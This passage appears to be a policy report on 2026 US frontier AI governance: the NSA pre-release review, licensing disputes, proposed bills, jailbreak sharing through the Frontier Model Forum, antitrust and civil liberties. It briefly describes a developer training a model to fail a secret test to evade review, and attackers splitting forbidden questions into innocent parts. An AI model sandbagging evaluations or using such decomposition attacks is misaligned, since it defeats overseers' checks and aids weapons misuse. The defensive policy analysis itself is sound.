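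The order divided the work among several departments, and in October Trump added a new body above them. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Clayton will lead a "Super Intelligence Force", which is to consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members. Trump calls Clayton his "AI czar".

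Clayton's formal task is narrower than that title suggests. Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind* quotes it as developing "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", which sounds more like preparing for emergencies than reviewing each new model. The NSA's director keeps the power to set the threshold. Clayton will still have influence over the review, because the director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, even though it belongs to the Pentagon. With three CAISI officials also due to move to the White House, control of AI policy is shifting from the Commerce Department to the people closest to the president.

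### Has the review become a licence?

The order creates no licence in the usual sense, which would bar a company from selling a product without permission and penalise it for doing so. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. The administration has kept to that position. In September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal and external safety audits, which is also voluntary. He has encouraged the industry to practise "self-policing", according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

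The opposing argument rests mainly on what happened in June. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded from the Fable 5 shutdown that developers now needed the government's permission to release a model. Two weeks later, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the restriction "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026) took the OpenAI case as evidence that Anthropic had not simply received special treatment.

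Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, made the fullest version of this case in August. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the administration decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. In his view, OpenAI's agreement was not really voluntary because the company had watched the government punish a competitor. A senior White House official saw the Anthropic case very differently. The official, whom the Atlantic Council quotes from Politico, said the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours to work with us".

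Conner also calls the shutdown a "stark contradiction" of the order, but the order's wording doesn't support this. Section 3(c) limits only what Section 3 authorises, while the Commerce Department relied on export-control law, and Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers. The assurance in Section 3(c) is accurate, but it gives developers very little protection. Section 5 also rules out any right that a company could enforce in court, so a developer that felt pressed into the review could not sue on the basis of Section 3(c).

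Developers have other reasons to join a voluntary scheme. hightechir points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that a developer must submit its model to learn whether it is covered, and that a say in choosing the trusted partners is a commercial advantage. Ropes & Gray expected a scheme with broad participation to become a standard of care. A developer that does not submit its models when most others do will find it difficult to explain that decision after an attack.

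Fear of another shutdown is harder to measure. Let *D* be the days of sales a developer loses by going through the review, *S* the days it would lose in a shutdown, and *q* the amount by which the review lowers the chance of a shutdown. If only sales mattered, the developer would take part when

D < q · S.

Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days. If the review delayed a launch by 30 days, no value of *q* would make it worthwhile, because the developer would lose fewer days even if a shutdown were certain. If the developer had planned ahead and lost only five days, the review would have to lower the chance of a shutdown by more than 26 percentage points (5/19) to be worthwhile. But developers have more to fear from the uncertainty around a shutdown than from losing another 19 days. Nobody at Anthropic knew on 12 June that the shutdown would last only 19 days. The company also faced a threat of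 criminal charges, and its customers had learned that their supplier could disappear overnight.

The government intervened twice in one month, once by order and once by request, both times before the framework existed. That is closer to a veto that officials use when a model alarms them, and "licence" overstates it. For a developer, such a veto may be worse than a licence, which usually comes with written criteria, a deadline and a right of appeal.

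Before Trump signed the order, Frazier and Rozenshtein warned that cancelling it would leave officials to improvise under pressure when a dangerous model appeared. This happened within weeks even though Trump had signed the order, because the agencies had not yet set up the procedure.

Because the review is voluntary, it could also cover too few models. The Congressional Research Service warns that major developers might decline to take part, or that the agencies might define covered models too narrowly. The order also does not address Chinese open-weight models such as GLM-5.2, which are only months behind American models in hacking ability.

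### What needs to be secret

The agencies have good reasons to classify the benchmark itself. A realistic hacking test may include flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals and show foreign governments which techniques the NSA knows. A developer that had seen the questions could also train its model to do badly on them and so avoid the review. De Mooy, who is critical of the framework, accepts that a review before release is reasonable and that some technical detail should stay classified.

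These reasons don't apply to the rules of the procedure. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how long a review may last, who can extend it or how a developer can appeal. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption. The government published the key lengths that made a product subject to control but kept its assessment methods secret, so a company could look up whether it needed a licence without learning how the NSA breaks codes.

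For AI, the nearest equivalent is the amount of computing used in training. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set its threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. A developer can work this out before training starts. A common estimate is

C ≈ 6 · P · T,

where *P* is the number of weights in the model and *T* the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would need about 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the American figure. The example also shows how easily a developer could stay below the line. Better training methods get more ability out of the same computing, too, and fine-tuning can add dangerous skills very cheaply. De Mooy therefore wants such a number to serve only as a first screen, with tests of what the model can do behind it.

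Without a public rule, a developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered and has little chance of contesting the result. In June, Anthropic could dispute the alarm over Fable 5 because it had the details of the jailbreak and could try the same prompts on other models. A developer that received only a classified score could not do this. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may get an explanation but has no right to one. De Mooy proposes giving developers written reasons, with only narrow redactions for security, and an appeal to another part of the government.

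Smaller companies are worse off. Semafor noted that a developer that hadn't been briefed would have to decide whether to opt in without knowing the terms. Foreign developers may also face objections from their own governments if they submit a model to an American intelligence agency.

Congress and the public can't check the review. Conner reports that several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. He gives a hypothetical in which officials name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democrats. Because the criteria are secret, outsiders wouldn't be able to detect this. Classification doesn't justify withholding information from Congress, whose intelligence committees routinely handle secrets.

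De Mooy says the public should at least get annual figures on how many models the agencies reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the agencies decided, and prompt notice of any restriction. Publishing this would reveal almost nothing about the benchmark. She also reports that, within days of the order, the administration told CAISI to stop issuing public assessments. CAISI published two more in July, so the instruction, if given, did not take full effect immediately.

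### Independent assessors

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody with the relevant expertise is in a position to catch a mistake. Her proposal would keep the review voluntary but have the Pentagon appoint FFRDCs, the privately run institutes that work for a government sponsor, as third-party assessors. She names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

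An FFRDC would evaluate the model, and cleared federal officials would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud services in a similar way through FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check a product's security before an agency authorises it. Liu concedes that an additional assessor would add time and expense, but she thinks this is manageable because the four institutes already have Pentagon contracts, secure buildings and suitable staff.

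Liu's main argument for FFRDCs is that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Few commercial testing companies have that independence. But FFRDCs depend on the government. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that center would be a poor choice to check the NSA's findings. The other three are further from the agency but still work mostly for the Pentagon. Such an assessor could catch technical errors and would probably be willing to report them, but it would be less reliable if senior officials badly wanted a particular answer.

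Liu also proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners that vary with an organisation's function. A power grid operator, for example, could then see whether it qualified and object if officials passed it over for a less suitable competitor. Publishing the criteria would cost very little and reveal no secrets, and NIST could start without waiting for Congress or the assessors. It would do more than the FFRDC proposal to prevent favouritism.

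### Mandatory review by the NSA

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026, which would give the NSA more power. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the regulations with the Pentagon, the NSA and other officials. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, along with information about its training, safety tests and planned release.

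| | Executive Order 14409 | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Mandatory for covered models |
| Dangers reviewed | Hacking | Hacking and chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days' access before partners get the model | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
| Effect of the findings | None stated | Release generally depends on following the NSA's recommendations |
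| If the government is late | Not stated | The developer may release the model |
| Updated models | Not mentioned | New review after a substantial modification |

This would in substance be a licensing system, since a developer generally could not release a covered model until it had followed the NSA's recommendations. Developers would still have one advantage over the voluntary order, because they would know when the review had to end. De Mooy, too, recommends that developers have the right to release a model if the government misses its deadline. Congress would also have given the government the clear legal authority it lacked in June.

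The NSA needs enough resources to finish its reviews before the deadline. At the earlier rate of six models in three months, the agency would be reviewing four models at a time if each review took the full 60 days, plus any substantially modified models. If it fell behind, a dangerous model could reach the public because nobody had finished testing it. The NSA might also protect itself by sending a long list of cautious recommendations just before the deadline.

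Gottheimer's bill doesn't address Liu's complaint about concentrated authority, because the NSA would both test the model and make the recommendations that largely determine when the developer could release it. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. That is a fair objection to most private testing companies but not to FFRDCs, which employ cleared staff and run secure laboratories. Congress could therefore combine the two plans by making the review mandatory and having an FFRDC check the NSA's findings.

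The bill has little time left in the current Congress and would have to start again in January 2027. Its chances may be better then. The Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). But Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in rules for frontier models in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain.

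Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a bill that competes with Gottheimer's proposal. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a powerful AI system after a serious incident. It covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. If an operator offers a system to others, the system must also have earned it at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. A company could calculate for itself whether its system met these thresholds, which it can't do with the NSA's. But a new model with no sales yet might not be covered, however dangerous it was.

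### Dividing the authority

The policy writer Anton Leicht argues that security control over frontier AI is coming and should be spread among institutions. Events in 2026 support his forecast. Within a few months, an administration that disliked regulation had banned one developer's products from federal agencies, taken two of its models off the market and asked a second developer to hold back a launch. A Democratic Congress is unlikely to ask for less oversight. People who oppose all government control may therefore have a better chance of influencing who exercises it than of preventing it.

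Dividing the authority among several agencies would make some abuses harder. An official who wanted to delay a company that competes with the president's friends would have to persuade several agencies, and a developer that lost its case with one could take it to another. Technical mistakes would also be easier to catch. The drawbacks are delay, confusion and more people with access to secrets. The Atlantic Council noted that in the spring of 2026 the Pentagon called Anthropic a threat to national security while the Commerce Department had a testing agreement with the company. Authority was already divided, but no one had decided which agency's view should prevail.

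Responsibilities would therefore have to be divided by type of work. The NSA could write and run the secret tests, an FFRDC could check the results, and NIST could publish the criteria for trusted partners. Developers could appeal to a court or to an agency with no part in the testing, and Congress would receive the figures on every review. An official who suspended a model in an emergency would need another institution's approval to keep it off the market.

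## Sharing threat information among developers and agencies

A review before release can show a model's capabilities, but many attacks become known only after the public has the model. Someone who finds a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards can try it on a competitor's product the same day, and it may well work. The first developer to notice could warn the others, and an intelligence agency might be able to tell them who was responsible. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, has run a channel for such warnings since 2025. Agencies take part in separate arrangements but still have no standing way to exchange classified information with developers.

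### The Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, settling the scope with the members' technical experts and lawyers took about a year. The agreement allows companies to share findings but doesn't require them to.

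The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from May, sets out what members may share:

- vulnerabilities, which are ways to make a model misbehave, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to break into a model or tamper with it, including who is behind them and what traces they leave;
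- capabilities of concern, such as help with biological weapons, skilled hacking, or acting without human control.

If one member finds a jailbreak that makes its model explain how to grow a dangerous virus and shares the wording, another member can try it on its own model, generate artificial examples to train the model to refuse, adjust its filters and search for past attempts. The Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all limited to safety and security, so the recipient could not use the jailbreak in a sales pitch against the company that reported it. Without that restriction, few companies would admit a weakness to their competitors.

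Pooling can help a lot even if each company notices little. If each of *n* companies has a chance *q* of spotting a new attack in its first week, the chance that at least one of them spots it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If six companies each have a 20% chance of noticing an attack, the chance that at least one notices it is 74%. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that the companies notice attacks independently. The warning also helps only if the attack works on the other companies' models and the company that notices it tells them.

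The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to write guidance, with test datasets, on questions about biology and hacking that could come from either a researcher or an attacker. The May brief says the exchange led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies, but the Forum has given no figures and no example of an attack that a warning stopped. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* called the details of implementation and use unclear. The Forum has since explained the rules much better than the results. It has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could, without helping attackers, publish how many warnings members sent and how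 quickly others acted on them.

Members can also bypass the Forum's channel. Amazon and Anthropic had both signed the agreement when Amazon took its report on Fable 5 to the government, and that report led to the model's withdrawal. The Forum gives a jailbreak as its first example of what members may share. Amazon may have had good reasons to alert officials, but a voluntary agreement does not guarantee that the developer will hear first or have time to check the finding.

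The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to explore sharing with governments. It wants to keep this separate from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria. California, for example, has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. The Forum argues that companies would say less if telling it about a near miss triggered a legal duty to report it. Aviation supports this argument up to a point. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and usually escape a penalty for unintentional violations. But this confidential channel doesn't replace airlines' duty to report accidents to the authorities.

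### What competition law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who fix prices or divide up customers break the law whatever their motives. For most other cooperation, judges weigh the benefits against the harm to competition. Exchanging information isn't illegal in itself, but it can be if it helps competitors raise prices or cut output together. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint promise by developers to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, even if its purpose is safety.

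In a 2014 joint statement, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that well-designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. They meant technical details such as malware signatures, not prices, costs, customers, output or business plans. The table applies the same distinction to frontier models. Courts have not tested these cases, so the ratings are estimates.

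| What developers might exchange | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| A jailbreak, an attacker's internet addresses or a fix | Low |
| A method of testing for dangerous abilities | Low, if each company decides how to use it |
| A finding that an unreleased model can help make a pathogen | Uncertain, because it also reveals what a competitor may soon sell |
| Prices, launch dates or training budgets | High |
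| A promise that nobody will release a model until all agree it is safe | High, unless Congress permits it |

American developers can legally share most safety findings, and the Forum's members have been doing so for more than a year. They face uncertainty about sharing findings that also reveal commercial plans, and serious legal risk if they agree on when to release models or how fast to develop them.

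The public debate in September 2026 blurred this difference. Amodei had called for the industry to slow down and for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (The Indian Express, *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, replied that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, since both could keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, made a similar complaint.

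OpenAI had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an antitrust waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, also thought that legitimate safety work needed no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs it now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. Amodei's request for a waiver makes more sense for his plan for developers to slow down together than for sharing information about jailbreaks.

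Friendly remarks from officials don't remove the antitrust risk, because customers and smaller competitors can also sue, and can win three times their losses. Companies have also had less written guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter aicentral. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial protection by letting companies that notify the government of a joint research project limit any damages to the actual loss.

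Developers could also describe a planned exchange to the Justice Department under its business review procedure, and the department would tell them whether it currently intended to challenge the exchange. This looks like the simplest remedy for the uncertain case in the table. The Forum could ask whether members may describe a dangerous ability without naming the model or its launch date. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed a firmer solution, a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract models' abilities. Congress would have to exclude launch dates from the exemption, or Ferguson's suspicion would be justified.

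Other legal problems may be harder than antitrust. In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director also asked for guidance on export controls and on when the public can obtain information that companies volunteer to agencies. The deemed-export rule might apply when an engineer gives a foreign colleague at another company the technical details of a model's dangerous ability, and a finding about nuclear weapons design may be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it exists.

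### The law of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies much firmer protection than the 2014 statement does. Under the Act, companies can share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with the government. Riley notes in *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law* that they can also share them with one another. An indicator might be the address an attack came from or a description of a flaw. CISA, an agency with the same initials as the Act, runs the government's side of the exchange. A company that follows the Act's rules is immune from lawsuits over the sharing. The Act also exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange this information for cybersecurity purposes, but not when they exchange prices, customer lists or competitive plans. Agencies can't release the indicators under freedom-of-information law or use them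 to regulate the company's lawful activities.

Congress wrote the Act to address attacks on computers, so the Act covers the Forum's subjects unevenly. An attempt to steal model weights is the kind of threat Congress had in mind. A jailbreak that turns a model against its user's own network probably qualifies too. A jailbreak that only gets the model to answer a question about viruses fits poorly, because nobody has attacked a computer system in the usual sense, and the Act excludes conduct that only violates a consumer product's terms of service. A finding that a new model is good at biology isn't an indicator under the Act. Developers therefore have the least protection for sharing these last two kinds of information, which may be what Congress most wants them to share.

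As of 4 December 2026, the Act was in force under the latest short extension, which ends on 11 December. Congress originally set it to expire in September 2025 and has let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act to 2035 and add a definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, but the Senate has not passed its own version. On 3 December the Senate majority leader began the procedure for a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill (Richman, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul has held up a long renewal because he wants it to include a provision on speech, according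 to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

After a lapse, companies could still share information legally, and anything they had already shared would stay protected. But they would lose immunity for new exchanges, so their lawyers would have to judge each one under the general law. These reviews would delay sharing, which matters a great deal when an attacker needs only hours.

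### The Treasury's clearinghouse

The Forum's members share information about flaws in models. The Treasury-led clearinghouse under Executive Order 14409 is meant to coordinate repairs of flaws that models find in other software. Volunteers were already struggling to keep up with reports of these flaws after Anthropic's open-source scan.

Two companies that scan the same program with similar models will often find the same flaws, and its maintainers shouldn't have to read both reports. A central office could combine duplicates, rank flaws by how many hospitals or banks depend on the software, and tell operators when a patch is urgent. CISA already keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, as Representative Andy Ogles pointed out at the June hearing that Hendrix transcribed. A central office would be most useful earlier, before attackers know about a flaw.

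The Treasury is an unusual choice to run the clearinghouse, since CISA has more experience with software flaws. It was probably chosen because it oversees security in the financial sector, where banks have shared threat information since the 1990s. Water companies and town halls know CISA better than they know the Treasury. Sorting reports also doesn't provide more people to write patches. Above all, a list of serious, unfixed flaws would be as valuable to a foreign intelligence service as a model that finds them. The clearinghouse would be safer if it deleted the technical details of each flaw once the software's maintainer had them. The Frontier Security Institute, a private body, has its own plan for a clearinghouse.

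### The cryptography findings

On 2 December 2026, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA announced that American developers had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers, the agencies and the companies had jointly assessed the discoveries and concluded that they posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The agencies didn't name the affected systems. They urged industry and government to upgrade faster because they expected criminals and hostile states to obtain similar models.

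The next day Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly backed the call and urged organisations to adopt NIST's post-quantum standards, which are encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. Those computers could solve the mathematical problems that protect most internet traffic today far faster than ordinary computers can. Several of these companies are fierce competitors, so their joint recommendation suggests that antitrust law does not stop them from speaking publicly about security.

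Anthropic had just published four papers on lattices, the mathematics behind two of those standards. According to the company, quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), unreleased Claude models found the results. Anthropic shared drafts with outside cryptographers before publishing. One result is a method by which a quantum computer could solve some of the underlying problems faster than known methods, but only for keys much longer than anyone uses. At real key lengths, it is far slower. Anthropic said this result lowered its long-term confidence in the structured lattices that both standards use, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones. The agencies have not said whether these were the discoveries they meant.

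It may seem odd to hurry towards standards just after finding a possible weakness in them. But the older methods will certainly fail against a large quantum computer, while the weakness in the new ones is so far theoretical. Delay is also costly because, as the NSA warned according to Associated Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026), adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read later. Suppose data has to stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and *z* years remain before somebody can break the old method. An organisation is already late if

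x + y > z.

A hospital that must protect records for 30 years and needs five years to change its systems is already late unless the old encryption stays secure for at least 35 years. The agencies could therefore say there was no immediate threat and still press everyone to start now.

This went much better than the argument over Fable 5 in June. The developers disclosed their findings privately, both sides examined them, and the agencies told the public what to do without explaining how to carry out an attack. It was also an easier case, because nobody had to withdraw a product and the advice didn't conflict with the developers' commercial interests. The public still has to take the conclusion on trust, since outside cryptographers can check Anthropic's published papers but not an assessment of systems the agencies won't name. A threat that is neither immediate nor widespread could still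 be serious for a few systems.

### Two plans for exchanging secrets

Meserole thinks the government should strengthen channels like these rather than build new ones. He told the June hearing that the new models' hacking skills followed a long trend that officials had failed to notice. In early 2025, for instance, researchers forecast that models would score 87% on a leading programming test by early 2026. The leading models reached about 80%, and Mythos then scored 93%. UK AISI's hacking tests fit his account less well, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the institute's own trends. His practical argument that people share information faster with partners they already trust is stronger, though he runs one of the channels he wants to strengthen.

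The existing channels mostly carry unclassified information. In September, for example, the NSA (2026), the FBI and CISA publicly warned that companies in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale, that is, training their own models on the American models' answers. But the agencies can't publish an intercepted message about a group that is trying to make a nerve agent. The AI Threat Fusion Center, a permanent centre that Hersman proposes, would share such secrets. Brianna Rosen and Christopher Covino of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy propose instead that the NSA extend its industry partnerships, through its AI Security Center, to frontier developers and the data centres that hold their weights.

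| | Hersman's fusion center | Rosen and Covino's NSA partnerships |
|---|---|---|
| Main danger | Misuse of models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Theft of weights and sabotage |
| Companies would send | Reports of suspicious users, with sensitive details removed | Signs of intrusion into their networks and data centres |
| Agencies would send | Classified intelligence on who seeks such weapons, and how | The NSA's analysis of the threats to those networks |
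| Recipients | Analysts from companies and agencies working together | Security teams at developers and data centres, and the NSA |
| Clearance | High-level clearances and classified computers for both sides | Not specified; the NSA shares much with defence suppliers unclassified |
| Institution | New | Existing |

The NSA plan could start sooner because the agency already helps defence suppliers watch for hackers, and a data centre needs much the same help whether it holds aircraft designs or model weights. A security team can block a suspicious network address without knowing how intelligence officers found it. The plan would do little to stop a paying customer from asking a model for help with a pathogen, because that doesn't involve a break-in.

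Hersman argues that the existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff to deal with such cases. She adds that companies and government have no established channel for biology, whereas cyber-attacks are common enough for both sides to have had practice. In the centre she proposes, an analyst who knew what a weapons programme was trying to buy could help a developer recognise the questions the programme's scientists would ask, and the developer could report if somebody was already asking them. The centre would support the Forum and CAISI, which would continue to handle unclassified work.

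The need for security clearances would limit what the centre could do for developers. Many of their engineers are foreign nationals, who generally can't get clearances, and a cleared employee couldn't tell uncleared colleagues why a filter had to change. Someone would have to turn the classified information into instructions that uncleared staff could use. NNSA did this for Anthropic's nuclear classifier, but it took a year for one subject and one company. A standing centre could do it faster and for every developer, which is perhaps the best argument for building one.

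Rosen and Covino also want a central point for AI risk information, but inside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It would combine secret intelligence with what CAISI learns from industry, then pass warnings to agencies and companies at suitable classification levels. They propose a separate exchange in which the major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt AI agents used for hacking. Their plan is therefore broader than the NSA partnerships. It differs from Hersman's mainly in that intelligence officials would run the hub, while she wants the companies to help establish it.

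### The civil-liberties objection

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, crimes and political opinions. If developers report suspicious conversations to intelligence agencies, the government could learn things it would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. Federal law limits when email and cloud providers may volunteer the contents of customers' messages, though courts have not settled how far it applies to chatbots. The 2015 Act overrides such limits for cyber threat indicators, but companies must first remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. The government can then use the indicators for some purposes besides computer security, including prosecuting fraud and identity theft.

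The NSA's involvement makes the objection stronger. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. This collection also picks up some Americans' messages, which the NSA, the FBI and the CIA can then search for without a warrant. In November, 27 civil-society groups reminded congressional leaders that officials had abused this power to spy on protesters, 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, and members of Congress (Macon (2026), in *Himes, GOP Senators Push To Slip FISA Spy Powers Into NDAA*). Their letter gives people a reason to doubt promises that an agency will use their data only for the stated purpose, although it wasn't about AI companies.

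In 2012 a Senate subcommittee found that reports from the fusion centers American states set up after the September 2001 attacks were often poor, rarely timely, and sometimes a danger to citizens' privacy. Staff at a centre for AI threats would face a similar temptation to pass on everything, because nobody wants to have withheld the one report that mattered. As with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, most of the people flagged would probably be innocent, and some could end up in an intelligence file because of one odd question.

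Hersman says her centre would need strong civil-liberty protections. These are compatible with its purpose because developers and agencies mostly need information from each other about methods, such as how an attacker splits up a forbidden question or which equipment a weapons programme lacks. Companies could leave out users' names unless officials obtain a court order. Officials would need an exception when lives are in immediate danger, as they already have with email providers, and a court could review each use of it afterwards. The NSA partnerships are less intrusive as long as they cover only signs of a break-in. But the traffic entering a developer's data centre includes its customers' questions, so the agreements would have to forbid the NSA from collecting or searching those questions.

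## The Frontier Security Institute and similar private institutes

The Frontier Security Institute offers to pass some of this information between companies and agencies. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched it in Washington on 2 June 2026. CAIS is best known for a one-sentence 2023 statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The new institute hopes to serve people who have to buy a model, write rules for its use or decide whether to rely on its answers.

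In its launch release, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) called the institute a "translation layer" between developers and the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. The institute was to start with how to secure advanced models, how militaries test and use them, and how AI affects stability between states. CAIS did not give a budget or name a board.

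### Leaders and fellows

Isaac "Ike" Harris, the executive director, spent 23 years as a naval surface warfare officer and commanded the destroyer USS Ramage. He also worked on China and technology in the Pentagon, for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and at Exiger, a supply-chain risk company. CAIS says he advised the defense secretary, but his Federation of American Scientists profile, *Executive Director, CAIS Federal*, instead lists him as an adviser to the under secretary for policy. It also lists him as the founder of a national security advisory firm.

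Jeremy Pelter, the chief operating officer, was acting commerce secretary in early 2025, before Howard Lutnick took over. He had also been deputy head of the bureau that runs export controls, which Lutnick later used against Fable 5. Aaron Frank, the research director, is a computational social scientist who used to work at RAND.

In July the Frontier Security Institute named 14 advisory fellows. Two are former CIA analysts, and several have worked at RAND or for DARPA. Others include a designer of wargames, a former export-control official and another destroyer captain. JC Herz has spent more than 20 years testing AI and autonomous systems for the Pentagon and DARPA, experience the institute needs. But none of the 14 biographies mentions a job at a frontier developer. For technical expertise in frontier AI, the institute will probably have to rely on CAIS, whose new president, Devin Kim,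 built training tools for xAI's Grok models.

### Four planned programmes

The fullest account of the institute's plans is a draft of its website from May 2026, before the launch. The draft is evidence of what the founders intended, but it may be out of date because the institute was directing readers to a permanent site by July. The draft's home page, *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, describes the institute as a "clearinghouse" and sets out four programmes. The press releases of June and July are vaguer, and neither mentions a clearinghouse.

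| Programme in the draft | What it would produce | Nearest equivalent in the releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab Distillation | Summaries of several developers' findings, without company names, for federal officials | "Closed-door analysis" |
| Test & Evaluation, with Scale AI | A framework for testing models for particular military and intelligence uses | "Third-party assessments"; no mention of Scale AI as a partner |
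| Strategic Deterrence | Research on how frontier AI affects the balance between nuclear powers | Work on geopolitical stability, and wargames |
| Policymaker Education, with George Mason University | A week-long certificate course for federal officials | A "curriculum for policymakers"; no mention of the university |

For Lab Distillation, staff would collect findings from several developers, remove the companies' names and write a summary. This is unrelated to the copying of models, which is also called distillation. If three developers had each seen users break a question about nerve agents into innocent-looking parts, an official would learn that the trick was common but not whose products it had worked on.

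Removing a developer's name from a finding protects it only if several companies could have been the source. If *n* developers are equally likely to be the source, a reader who guesses has a 1/*n* chance of being right, or about 17% with six developers. In the spring of 2026, UK AISI had found only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models could finish its 32-step attack. If a report had described such a model without naming its developer, outsiders would have had two candidates, and the company whose model it wasn't would have known it was the other's. The most alarming findings tend to come from the most advanced model, so their source is the hardest to hide.

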